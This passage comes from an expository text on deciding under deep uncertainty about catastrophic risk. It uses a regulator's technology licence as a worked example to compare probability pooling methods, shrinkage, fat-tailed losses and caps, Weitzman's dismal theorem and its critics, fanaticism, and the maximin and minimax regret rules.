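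This argument is good only if the low figures already allow for the chance that the models behind them are flawed. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the formula by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, that each model has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it is. Correcting all five estimates in this way raises the linear pool only from 2.22% to 2.30%, but it raises the logarithmic pool nearly fivefold, from 0.10% to 0.48%. The licence still passes, at about +$5.2bn. A single answer of exactly 0% brings the logarithmic pool to zero whatever the other experts say, and some AI researchers gave that answer in the 2023 survey.

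The theoretical argument for logarithmic pooling is that the regulator gets the same result whether she updates on new evidence before or after pooling the five estimates. Suppose a warning sign appears that is ten times as likely if the technology is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, everyone should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten. Logarithmic pooling then gives 1.01% in either order, just enough to reverse the verdict. Linear pooling at fixed weights gives 18.5% if she pools first and 12.6% if she updates first.

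Statisticians call a pooling method *externally Bayesian* if updating on new evidence before pooling gives the same result as updating afterwards. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that logarithmic pools with weights summing to one are the only such methods, provided the pooled value for each outcome depends only on that outcome and the probabilities the experts gave it. *LLM-Prior* (2025), a framework for drawing probability distributions out of language models and merging them, adopts the logarithmic pool chiefly because it has this property. For the licence example, a system built that way would probably show the user the +$9bn result rather than the −$12.2bn one.

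It is less clear whether the property is desirable. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that it is not an appealing requirement when the experts started from different prior beliefs. For example, the 10% model gave the warning sign a higher probability than the other models did, so seeing the sign is evidence for that model as well as evidence of danger. Keeping the weights fixed ignores the evidence for the model. If the regulator instead raises the 10% model's weight from 20% to about 32%, as Bayes' rule requires, linear pooling also gives 18.5% in either order.

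Part of the dispute is about what the experts report. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, compare pooling people's predictions of the next event with pooling their whole distributions over how often such events happen. Suppose two engineers each begin with no idea of a failure rate, then one sees no failures in 98 tests and the other sees nine in a different 98. The standard formula puts the chance of failure on the next test at 1% for the first engineer and 10% for the second. The logarithmic pool of those two predictions is 3.2%. But pooling their full distributions logarithmically is equivalent to averaging their data, which gives 4.5 failures in 98 tests and a prediction of 5.5%, the arithmetic mean of 1% and 10%. Someone who had seen all 196 tests would predict 5.05%. So a preference for pooling distributions logarithmically can be a reason to average the predictions linearly.

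### Letting evidence set the weights

*Bayesian model averaging* is linear pooling with weights that change as evidence arrives. The analyst gives each model a starting weight, multiplies it by the probability that the model assigned to what was then observed, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new weight of model *i* = *w*ᵢ × P(data | model *i*) ÷ the sum of the same product over all models

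Suppose that ten similar technologies have already come into use without a catastrophe, and that each model's probability applied independently to every one of them. The probability of this safe record is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, under the 10% model and almost 100% under the 0.001% model. If the models start with equal weights, updating on the record lowers the 10% model's weight from 20% to about 8.2% and the pooled probability from 2.22% to 1.06%. The recommendation is still to refuse the licence, because the expected loss exceeds the benefit by $0.6bn. An eleventh safe technology would lower the pooled probability to 0.99%, and the regulator would grant the licence.

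If counting eleven precedents instead of ten changes the recommendation, then the recommendation also depends on what counts as a precedent. A safe record does little to separate the lower estimates, because such a record is nearly certain whether the risk is 0.001% or 0.1%. If the technology has no real precedents, the weights stay where the analyst first set them, and the method reduces to linear pooling. The method also always gives zero weight to models that nobody has thought of.

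### What forecasting records can settle

Theory does not settle whether to use linear or logarithmic pooling, but according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), logarithmic pooling has performed very well on real-world data and typically better than linear pooling. The study usually cited is from 2014, by Satopää and colleagues, who pooled the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. The difference can be small, however. On 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average squared error was 0.116 for the logarithmic pool and 0.122 for the linear pool when recent forecasts counted for more. Removing that extra weight on recent forecasts raised the error of either method by more than the difference between the two.

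These results apply poorly to the licence decision. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two estimates, the arithmetic mean and the logarithmic pool fall on the same side of 50%. The two methods can lead to different decisions only when the decision threshold is some other probability, such as the licence's break-even point of 1%. A squared-error score weights every threshold between 0% and 100% equally, so thresholds below 2% get only a fiftieth of the weight. The Metaculus comparison also covered only forecasts between 1% and 99%, so it provides almost no evidence about estimates of 0.1% or less.

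Crowds of tournament forecasters also often give probabilities that are too close to 50%. Several studies found that *extremizing*, which means multiplying the average log odds by a number above one, improved their scores. With a multiplier of 1.5, the licence's logarithmic pool would fall from 0.1% to about 0.003%. This correction may not suit experts on catastrophe, because there is no comparable evidence that people who give low estimates of catastrophe should go lower still.

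A direct test of the formulas would need forecasts of catastrophes whose outcomes become known. Across a hundred equally risky licences, the regulator would expect about two catastrophes if the linear pool were right and probably none if the logarithmic pool were. Even then, she would have an 11% chance of seeing none if the true probability were 2.2%. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Forecasting records are more useful for choosing the weights than for choosing the formula, because a source that does badly on ordinary questions in its field probably deserves less trust on questions about catastrophes.

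### Overlapping evidence

All three pools give an answer somewhere between the lowest and the highest estimate, which is wrong if the sources have separate evidence. Suppose everyone starts from a 0.1% probability of catastrophe, and two teams then make independent discoveries that each justify raising it to 1%. Anyone who knew of both discoveries should go higher than 1%. Tammet and colleagues give the formula for this case, in which π is the shared starting probability:

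combined odds = *o*₁ × *o*₂ × (1 − π)/π

The combined probability is about 9.2%, and the expected net benefit is roughly −$82bn. If both teams had instead read the same report, the combined probability should stay at 1%, where the regulator is indifferent.

Language models are likely much closer to the second case, because their training texts overlap. Suppose a program adds ten language models to the regulator's five models, and all ten output 10%, the median in Kauk's study. The program could count them as ten estimates, or as one on the assumption that their outputs all derive from the same sources.

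| Method | Counted as ten estimates | Counted as one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.4%, refuse | 3.5%, refuse |
| Median | 10%, refuse | 0.55%, license |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3%, refuse | 0.22%, license |

Counting the answers separately reverses the verdict under both methods meant to resist outliers. A median can protect against one strange estimate but not against ten copies of it. The answers should count as somewhere between one and ten independent estimates, and as just under two if their correlation is 0.5, the value assumed earlier for Kauk's models.

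The correlation is hard to know, and a single correction for it may not be enough. Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources that shared one piece of evidence and each had one of their own. They multiplied both sources' log odds by the same number, trying every value between 0.5 and 2.5. No value recovered the correct probability, because the right adjustment depended on what each piece of evidence showed in that case. They conclude that practical systems may need to record which evidence the sources share. For a language model, that would mean tracing its answer to particular training texts, which an outside user can rarely do.

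### Shrinkage and the optimizer's curse

Even a single unbiased estimate becomes misleading when someone chooses it for being favourable. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes three alternatives whose true values are all zero. An analyst estimates each value with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The estimates are unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that alternative should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With thirty alternatives, the expected disappointment is about 2.04. It is smaller when the alternatives' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some wrongly simulated figures in the original article, but this pattern remained.

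When a regulator ranks technologies by expected net benefit, the curse tends to favour those whose dangers have been underestimated. If thirty technologies have the same benefit and possible loss as in the licence example, and each has a true catastrophe probability of 1%, none is worth more than zero. If the estimates of that probability are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction, the lowest of the thirty will be around 0.01%. The technology with that estimate will appear to be worth $9.9bn, and an automated screening program will rank it first.

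Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst would have believed without the estimate. The result lies between the estimate and the prior, and statisticians call the movement towards the prior *shrinkage*. Holden Karnofsky made a similar case to donors in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Critics had asked why GiveWell recommended charities on the strength of the evidence for them instead of simply ranking them by explicit expected value. Karnofsky thought these critics were often making a fundamental mistake, because a high figure from a rough calculation deserves less belief than the same figure from a careful one. He also doubted that anyone could usually express the proper adjustment as a formula.

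For probabilities that span many powers of ten, it makes sense to shrink on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the regulator's prior for log₁₀ *p* is normal, with a mean of −4, which corresponds to 0.01%, and a standard deviation of 1. She receives a single estimate of 10%, or −1 on this scale, and judges that its error also has a standard deviation of 1. Since the prior and the estimate are equally precise, her new distribution is centred halfway between them at −2.5, with a standard deviation of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

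The median of this distribution is 10^−2.5, or 0.32%. The mean is higher because the distribution, converted back to ordinary probabilities, has a long tail on the right:

mean = 0.32% × exp[(2.303 × 0.71)²/2] ≈ 0.32% × 3.76 ≈ 1.2%

(A small part of the distribution lies above 100%, which is impossible for a probability, but cutting it off still leaves a mean of about 1.2%.) The median is below the 1% break-even probability and the mean is above it, so the licence is worth +$6.8bn at the median and −$1.9bn at the mean. Plain expected-value analysis leads to refusal even though there is about a 76% chance that the true probability is below 1%, because with a fixed loss only the mean matters. A program that reports the median, 0.32%, as its "adjusted estimate" and multiplies it by the loss overvalues the licence by almost $9bn and recommends granting it instead of refusing it.

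The prior can affect the verdict as much as the evidence does. If the regulator had centred her prior on 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the mean would have been about 0.4% and the licence would have passed. For familiar risks, she could estimate the prior from a group of similar cases, as in hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Smith and Winkler used this method, as did a similar article a year later, whose author went on to write the 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse*. But an unprecedented technology has no such group, so two careful regulators with the same estimate could start from different priors and reach opposite decisions.

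## How the size of the loss enters: fat tails and caps

The possible loss in the licence example has so far had a fixed size of $1,000bn, so only the mean of the catastrophe probability mattered. But people who do not know how likely a catastrophe is rarely know how much it would cost. Suppose the regulator has settled on a probability of 1%, and thinks that a catastrophe would cost at least $100bn, with no definite upper limit. She describes the loss with a *Pareto distribution*, a standard formula for quantities that are occasionally enormous:

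P(loss > *x*) = (100/*x*)^0.5

Here *x* is in billions of dollars, and the exponent, 0.5, controls how quickly large losses become unlikely. The probability of exceeding a given loss halves each time that loss quadruples. A catastrophe has a 50% chance of costing more than $400bn, a 10% chance of costing more than $10,000bn and a 1% chance of costing more than $1,000,000bn.

The average of this distribution is infinite, because the losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. To get a usable number, the regulator needs a *cap*, a level above which every loss counts as equal to the cap. With a cap of *L*, the average loss is the minimum of 100 plus the area under the probability curve from 100 to *L*:

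average capped loss = 100 + ∫(100/*x*)^0.5 d*x* = 20√*L* − 100

| Cap ($bn) | Average loss in a catastrophe ($bn) | Expected loss at 1% ($bn) | Expected net benefit of licensing ($bn) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 532 | 5.3 | +4.7 | license |
| 3,025 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | indifferent |
| 10,000 | 1,900 | 19 | −9 | refuse |
| 100,000 | 6,225 | 62 | −52 | refuse |

The verdict reverses at a cap of about $3,000bn, even though the probability and the distribution stay the same. An exponent of 0.5 is a severe assumption. Without a cap, the average loss is finite only when the exponent is above one. If the exponent were 1.5, the uncapped average would be $300bn, and the licence would pass with a net benefit of $7bn.

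A program might instead *truncate* the distribution, dropping every loss above the limit and rescaling the remaining probabilities. The average loss is then 10√*L*, and the verdict reverses only when the limit reaches $10,000bn. At a limit of $5,000bn, the licence fails by about $3bn under a cap and passes by about $3bn under truncation.

### Caps that nobody chose

A program that estimates the average loss by simulation has an implicit cap, even if its designers never set one, because it cannot count losses it never draws. Suppose it simulates 100 possible futures. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains a catastrophe, in which case the licence appears to be worth the full $10bn. If one does, the typical loss is $400bn, so the expected loss is $4bn and the program still recommends the licence. With 10,000 futures there will be about 100 catastrophes, and the largest will typically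 cost about $2,000,000bn, which alone adds about $200bn to the expected loss. The number of simulations, which people often choose for speed, can therefore reverse the recommendation.

Limits can also come from the input data. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, noticed one in the IPCC's 2007 assessment. In one summary of published research, the panel had altered the distributions of climate sensitivity to give zero probability to values above 10°C. Anyone who used those distributions in a cost-benefit analysis would have adopted that limit, probably without knowing it.

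The damage function may also contain a cap. Many climate models multiply output by a fraction that shrinks as temperature rises, so the loss can never exceed 100% of output, however many people die. Below that cap, the estimated loss still depends heavily on the choice of function. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two functions at 10°C of warming. The one in DICE, William Nordhaus's well-known climate economics model, gives a 19% loss of output, while Pindyck's own simple function gives a 91% loss of consumption.

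### The dismal theorem

The regulator simply assumed a *fat tail*, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when data are limited, even if the underlying process has thin tails. He called the result the *dismal theorem*.

His model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and *C* in the future, after subtracting climate damage. He works with *y* = ln *C*, so a value of −4.6 means that consumption has fallen by 99%. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

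- Future growth is *y* = *μ* + *sz*. The analyst knows the mean *μ* but not the scale *s*, which controls how widely outcomes spread. The random term *z* has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and it may be thin-tailed, like the normal distribution.
- Before seeing any data, the analyst gives each value of *s* a weight proportional to *s*^−*k*. Weitzman chose this form because it does not depend on the units of measurement.
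- The analyst has a finite number, *n*, of independent observations of *y*.
- *Relative risk aversion*, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption rises as people become poorer, stays above some positive number as consumption approaches zero.

Economists usually meet the last condition with a utility function that has *constant relative risk aversion*, *U*(*C*) = *C*^(1−*η*)/(1−*η*). Marginal utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption, is then *C*^−*η*. If *η* is 2 and people's consumption falls to a hundredth of its old level, an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to them as before.

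If the analyst knew *s* and the distribution were normal, expected marginal utility would be exp(−*ημ* + *η*²*s*²/2), which is finite. When *s* is unknown, she has to average over every value the data allow. More data make large values of *s* less likely but never rule them out, and these values make extreme outcomes more probable. Averaging therefore turns the normal distribution into a Student-*t* distribution, whose density far from the centre falls only as |*y*|^−(*n*+*k*).

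Expected marginal utility is now the integral of *e*^(−*ηy*) times this density. If *η* is 2 and *n* + *k* is 10, the density falls by a factor of about 1,000 between *y* = −10 and *y* = −20, while marginal utility rises by a factor of almost 500 million. More data would make the density fall faster, but with any finite amount of data, marginal utility eventually rises faster than the density falls, so the integral is infinite. Expected marginal utility determines how much consumption people should give up today for one extra guaranteed unit in the future, so that amount is infinite too. Taken literally, Pindyck writes, this implies that society should sacrifice close to 100% of GDP to limit warming.

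Weitzman kept the model's answer finite by setting a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to *λ*, a price for survival modelled on the *value of a statistical life*, which economists calculate from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. He put the value of an individual life at roughly 100 times consumption per head, and thought the value of a civilisation was presumably much higher. The theorem is that, for any *n* and *k*, expected marginal utility grows without limit as *λ* does.

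He gave an example in which *η* is 2, *λ* is 1,000 and a life-ending catastrophe has a probability of 0.5%. People would then pay about 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. His utility function gives a simple formula for this share when *η* is 2 and the probability is *q*:

share of consumption = *qλ*/(1 + *qλ*)

The share is 33% at a *λ* of 100 and 98% at a *λ* of 10,000. It never exceeds 100%, but whether it is closer to a third or to the whole depends on *λ*, a price that nobody has observed.

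### Replies to the theorem

Pindyck thinks unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. An extra dollar may be worth an enormous amount to someone close to starvation, but not an infinite amount. He compared two distributions of warming that both give about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The thin-tailed exponential distribution gives a 0.67% chance of exceeding 10°C, and the fat-tailed Pareto distribution gives a 4.1% chance. He then assumed marginal utility stops rising once warming reaches a certain temperature.

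| Temperature at which marginal utility stops rising | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63 |
| Never | 13 | infinite |

These values follow from Pindyck's formulas with *η* set to 2. With a low cap, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention because it has more probability at moderately high temperatures. Pindyck is right that a fat tail does not by itself imply a stricter policy. But the last column also supports Weitzman, since the fat-tailed result keeps rising with the cap while the thin-tailed one levels off at 13.

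Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that Weitzman's theorem holds only under limited conditions, which leave out a wide range of uncertain situations. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that bounding utility or trimming the distribution removes the infinity but leaves a large number that depends on obscure details of the trimming. The example with the $3,000bn threshold has the same problem.

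In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history by fitting Pareto distributions to the worst falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was 4.22 for the whole sample and 2.36 for falls of more than 70%. He calculated that with an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show. He seems to have mixed two definitions of the exponent. Under the definition used in his chart, the threshold would be 3. For the worst collapses it would be only 2.36, with a margin of error of 0.75, so the usual risk-aversion value of 2 may not be below it. These were also collapses of single countries, which could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid.

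Christopher Costello and co-authors argued in 2010 that a maximum possible temperature would also remove the infinity. Nordhaus proposed a maximum of about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, based on 400,000 years of ice-core data. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts that physics may limit warming by any given date but denies that this limits the economic loss, because consumption could reach zero at a temperature below the maximum. The standard damage functions rule this out only because they keep consumption above zero even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If zero consumption has any positive probability and *η* is at least 1, expected utility is minus infinity even without a fat tail. A maximum temperature therefore removes the infinity only if consumption also has a floor, and Weitzman's question about the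 height of that floor still has to be answered.

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange also object that the theorem concerns the value of the first small amount sent to the future, not the total amount worth sending. Suppose that people consume 1 unit today and have a 99% chance of having 1 unit in the future and a 1% chance of having nothing. With logarithmic utility (*η* = 1) and no discounting, the first small amount they store is infinitely valuable. Yet the best plan is to store only about 6.8% of today's consumption, because once they have a small reserve, adding to it is worth much less.

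This holds for anything that people can store with certainty, such as food. Millner points out that cutting emissions is different, because it changes the odds of a bad future without guaranteeing anyone a reserve in it. He assumes that the density of extreme temperatures falls as *T*^−*g* and that damage grows as *T*^*γ*. Expected utility is then finite only if

*g* > 1 + *γ*(*η* − 1)

With *g* = 2, from a simple model of climate feedbacks, and *γ* = 2, from DICE, expected utility is finite only if *η* is below 1.5. For any higher *η*, if no policy can make the tail thinner, expected utility is infinitely negative under every policy, so the analysis cannot rank them. A regulator who refuses a licence is also changing the odds of a catastrophe, so she can take little reassurance from Horowitz and Lange's objection.

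Millner thinks only the criticism of the utility function succeeds, and he suggests a function whose marginal utility levels off smoothly near zero. In his example, the value of a sure future unit changes by a factor of about 100 million as one parameter moves from 0.001 to 1, but very little after that. He also cites a proof that when utility has a lower and an upper limit, events of sufficiently small probability cannot change the ranking of two policies. However, the events an analyst is worried about may not be improbable enough for this result to apply. In the licence example with a $100,000bn cap, losses above $3,000bn have a total probability of only 0.18%, but they turn a break-even licence into one that fails by $52bn.

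None of the replies fully answers Weitzman's complaint about sensitivity, though together they defeat the idea that society should spend almost everything it has, a view Weitzman himself did not hold. *The end of cost-benefit analysis*, an online teaching text, says he showed the method to be obsolete, but his answer to Nordhaus recommends still using it, trying many different assumptions about extremes and respecting the conclusions that hold up. Nordhaus suggests a similar test for deciding how far from an earthquake fault to build. Planners could start with the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then include rarer ones and see whether the safe distance levels off. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the decision depends on how much of the tail they include.

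### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if a tiny probability of a sufficiently vast outcome always outweighs a certain, moderate one. Capping the loss is one way to keep expected value from being fanatical. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay however unlikely the impact is, even if its probability is a decimal point followed by almost a million zeros.

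Plain expected value is fanatical even when every loss is finite. Suppose someone tells the regulator that the technology has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a loss of 10¹⁴ billion dollars. The expected loss is $100bn, so she should refuse the licence. If she replies that the probability is a thousand times smaller, they can make the loss a thousand times larger. Anyone who posts a scenario with a large enough loss could similarly reverse the verdict of an automated system that collects scenarios from the internet.

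The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed why it is hard to avoid preferring a tiny chance of an enormous prize to a certain, smaller one. Someone could exchange a certain prize for a 99.9% chance of one ten times as large, then repeat the exchange, each time multiplying the prize by 10 and the probability of winning by 0.999. Each exchange looks like an improvement, but after 20,000 of them the chance of winning anything is about two in a billion. People who dislike that result must either reject one of the exchanges, giving up a tenfold gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas consider all of the options unattractive, including the fanatical one of accepting the final gamble.

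Hayden Wilkinson goes further and defends fanaticism. He argues, among other things, that people who reject it may have to base their choices on facts that those choices cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. A cap on total losses could have this effect. If losses elsewhere have already reached the cap, a further catastrophe adds nothing to the counted loss, so the regulator would have to know about unrelated disasters before she could value this one. A cap also makes some precautions worthless. With a cap of $100,000bn, the regulator would pay nothing for a measure that reduced a loss from $1,000,000bn to $100,000bn.

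Bradley Monton argues instead that people may ignore probabilities below some threshold. He reasons roughly that maximizing expected value is usually justified by how well it works over many repetitions, but each person lives only once, so this justification doesn't apply to events that will almost certainly never happen. His argument resembles Knight's point about single cases, and it would let the regulator ignore the one-in-a-trillion story.

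A probability threshold is difficult to apply because an event's probability depends on how someone describes it. A catastrophe with a probability of 0.1% is well above a threshold of one in 100,000. If an analyst divides it into 1,000 equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of one in a million, and a program that checks them one at a time will ignore them all. Small risks also accumulate. A million independent decisions that each carry a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Weitzman objected to setting small probabilities to exactly zero just because they are imprecise. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula accounts for the chance that a tiny estimate comes from a flawed argument, which is another reason for caution. Using a threshold to dismiss invented stories is easier to justify than using one to dismiss risks with some physical evidence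 behind them.

Applying expected value to one danger at a time also creates a budget problem. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP on prevention if it were the only one. Preventing all twelve would take 120% of GDP, but a program that evaluates each danger separately could recommend all twelve measures.

### Lives, civilisations and future generations

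The right cap depends partly on what a catastrophe destroys and how an analyst prices it. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10m. At that price, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80,000,000bn, which is 800 times the highest cap in the earlier table.

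Using this figure as the loss in the original licence example lowers the break-even probability from 1% to about one in eight million. Even under the most optimistic of the five models, where the probability of catastrophe is 0.001%, the expected loss is $800bn, so the regulator would refuse the licence under every model. The regulator would grant the licence under the most optimistic model only if the price of a life were below $125,000.

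Nobody could pay $80,000,000bn. The figure extrapolates from the price people reveal for very small risks, and it is most reasonable when the risk to each person is also very small. For larger risks, people run out of money, which is why the share in Weitzman's formula levels off below 100%. Nordhaus has pointed to low spending on asteroid defence as evidence that people would not pay much to avoid extinction. Millner doubts this inference because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate a society's total willingness to pay, and a small group of decision-makers is unlikely to include them.

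Counting only people alive today also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Pindyck allows for them by multiplying marginal utility in a catastrophe by some number, but the number is a judgment. Discounting limits how much future generations can add to the loss. At a constant 3.5% a year, an equal benefit every year forever is worth only about 29 times one year's benefit, so a million further years of civilisation add almost nothing to the value of the first few centuries. If future lives were not discounted, the loss would grow in proportion to how long humanity might have survived.

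How deaths count also depends on which theory of population the welfare function uses. Suppose a catastrophe kills half of eight billion people and leaves the survivors' wellbeing unchanged at 10, on a scale where 0 is a life barely worth living.

| Welfare measure | Before (billions, except average) | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wellbeing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total wellbeing | 80 | 40 | 40 |
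| Total wellbeing above a critical level of 2 | 64 | 32 | 32 |

Millner notes that Weitzman's model can account for changes in population only if welfare means average wellbeing, and by that measure four billion deaths make no difference here. DICE uses total wellbeing. Millner favours the critical-level version, in which an additional life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds a set level. This version gives catastrophes less weight than total wellbeing does. A program that measures the loss only as a fall in output per head is using something close to average wellbeing.

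The regulator should apply whichever price it chooses to benefits as well as losses. If the technology would also lower some other risk of extinction by one in 50,000, that reduction is worth $1,600bn at $10m a life, twice the expected loss under the most optimistic model. The $10bn of ordinary benefits then hardly matters, and the sign of the total depends on the difference between two very small probabilities.

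## Decision rules that give the models no weights

Pooling the five estimates in the licence example required a weight for each model, and the verdict could depend on those weights. Equal weights are a common fallback. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) considers them essentially arbitrary, because having no information about the probabilities is no reason to think they are equal.

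Decision theorists have devised several rules that use the models without weighting them. Let *V*(*a*, *i*) be the expected net benefit of action *a* under model *i*. With the loss again fixed at $1,000bn, refusing the licence is worth zero under every model, while licensing is worth between −$90bn and +$9.99bn, depending on the model. One action *dominates* another if it does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports a consensus that decision makers should not choose a dominated action. Neither action dominates the other here, so the regulator needs a further rule.

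### Maximin

Under the *maximin* rule, the regulator finds the worst result for each action and takes the action whose worst result is best:

choose the action *a* with the largest value of minᵢ *V*(*a*, *i*)

Licensing is worth −$90bn at worst, under the 10% model. Refusing is worth zero, so she refuses.

The rule has two versions that are easy to confuse. The statistician Abraham Wald applied it to the possible states of the world. If "catastrophe" is one of those states, the worst result of licensing is a loss of $990bn, and the regulator must refuse even if every model gives catastrophe a probability of one in a billion. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler applied the rule to expected values under a set of probability distributions. Under their version, called *maximin expected utility* and used in the formula above, the regulator refuses only if at least one model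 gives a probability above the 1% break-even point.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's version can explain a well-known experiment that Farber describes. One urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and a second holds both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they must bet on. No single probability can justify both preferences, because if the second urn is less than half red, it must be more than half blue. But someone who assumes the worst about each bet separately will avoid the second urn both times.

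Standard expected-utility theory rules out this behaviour with the independence axiom, which says that if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing each with the same third gamble should not change the preference. According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third gamble is a sure thing. Other mixtures can work as a hedge. Suppose one project gains $10bn if a theory is right and loses $10bn if it is wrong, and a second project does the reverse. Each could lose $10bn, but a half share in both nets zero either way, so a cautious person can reasonably prefer the mixture to either project.

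### Weighing the best case against the worst

Maximin ignores everything an action might achieve if things go well. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each action by a weighted average of its worst and best results, a rule now usually called *α-maxmin*:

score of *a* = α × minᵢ *V*(*a*, *i*) + (1 − α) × maxᵢ *V*(*a*, *i*)

The number α measures pessimism on a scale from 0 to 1, and at α = 1 the rule is the same as maximin. The licence scores −90α + 9.99(1 − α), or 9.99 − 99.99α, which falls below zero once α exceeds about 0.10. At α = 0.1, a regulator puts nine times as much weight on the best case as on the worst and is almost exactly indifferent.

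Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, based his α-precautionary principle on this rule. In his main example, one model gives an expected harm of $1bn and another gives $10bn, and nobody knows how likely either model is to be right. Leaving aside risk aversion, which he would build into each figure, the decision-maker treats the harm as α × $10bn + (1 − α) × $1bn, which is $5.5bn when α is 0.5 and $9.1bn when α is 0.9. She can then compare this figure with the benefits of going ahead.

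Farber thinks the method suits government because officials have to answer only three questions: what the best plausible case is, what the worst plausible case is, and how optimistic to be in balancing the two. Politicians and the public can understand these questions, whereas analysts tend to bury the same judgments in technical work. He also suggests that a central oversight office could set benchmark values of α and ask agencies to justify departures from them.

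α-precaution is less restrictive of new technology than maximin. Farber's example is nanotechnology, which might bring cheap clean water and better cancer treatment but might also damage people's lungs. He concludes that α-precaution would probably not justify blocking research, given the possible benefits, but would justify limits on public exposure until more is known.

A large enough worst case can still determine the result when α is small. In one of Farber's calculations for climate change, the worst case is a loss of $1,000 trillion, the best case is a gain of $1 trillion, and α is 0.01. The weighted result of doing nothing is still a loss of about $9 trillion. Farber accepts that someone has to cut off a fat tail at a plausible worst case, and suggests that weighting that case heavily can make up for the worse outcomes left out. This is a rough substitute for the cap on losses discussed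 earlier. The regulator now has to choose both the cut-off and α, and changing either can reverse the recommendation.

### Minimax regret

*Regret* is the difference between what an action achieves under a model and what the best available action would have achieved under the same model:

regret of *a* under model *i* = max*ᵦ* *V*(*b*, *i*) − *V*(*a*, *i*)

where *b* ranges over all the available actions. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest.

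| Model's probability of catastrophe | Better action | Regret from licensing ($bn) | Regret from refusing ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | license | 0 | 9.99 |
| 0.01% | license | 0 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | license | 0 | 9 |
| 1% | either | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | refuse | 90 | 0 |

The largest regret is $90bn from licensing and $9.99bn from refusing, so under minimax regret the regulator refuses. Maximin gives the same verdict, but this agreement depends partly on how high the highest estimate is. If it were 1.5% instead of 10%, licensing would be worth −$5bn at worst, and the regulator would still refuse under maximin. Under minimax regret she would license, because the largest regret from licensing would be $5bn, which is less than the $9.99bn from refusing.

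*Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a larger gap between the rules. The results of two policies depend on one uncertain number. Across its plausible range, the first policy scores between about 6 and 69, and the second between about 16 and 24. Maximin selects the second policy because its worst score is higher. Minimax regret selects the first, because it could score at most 18 points less than the second, while the second could score 52 points less than the first. At the best estimate of the uncertain number, both policies score about 20, so an analyst who ignored the uncertainty would be indifferent between them.

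Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out a weakness of maximin that minimax regret avoids. Suppose the regulator adds a sixth model, in which an unrelated disaster happens whatever she does and costs $2,000bn, or $0.1bn less if she grants the licence. Maximin now leads her to grant it, because the worst result of granting is −$1,999.9bn and the worst result of refusing is −$2,000bn. The $90bn difference under the 10% model no longer affects the choice. Under minimax regret, the new model adds a regret of only $0.1bn to refusing, and the verdict stays the same.

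Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they minimised the worst cost and slightly lower, at 0.329, when they minimised the largest regret. Planners who know that the scenarios are equally likely could do better still by minimising the average cost directly.

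### Granting part of the licence

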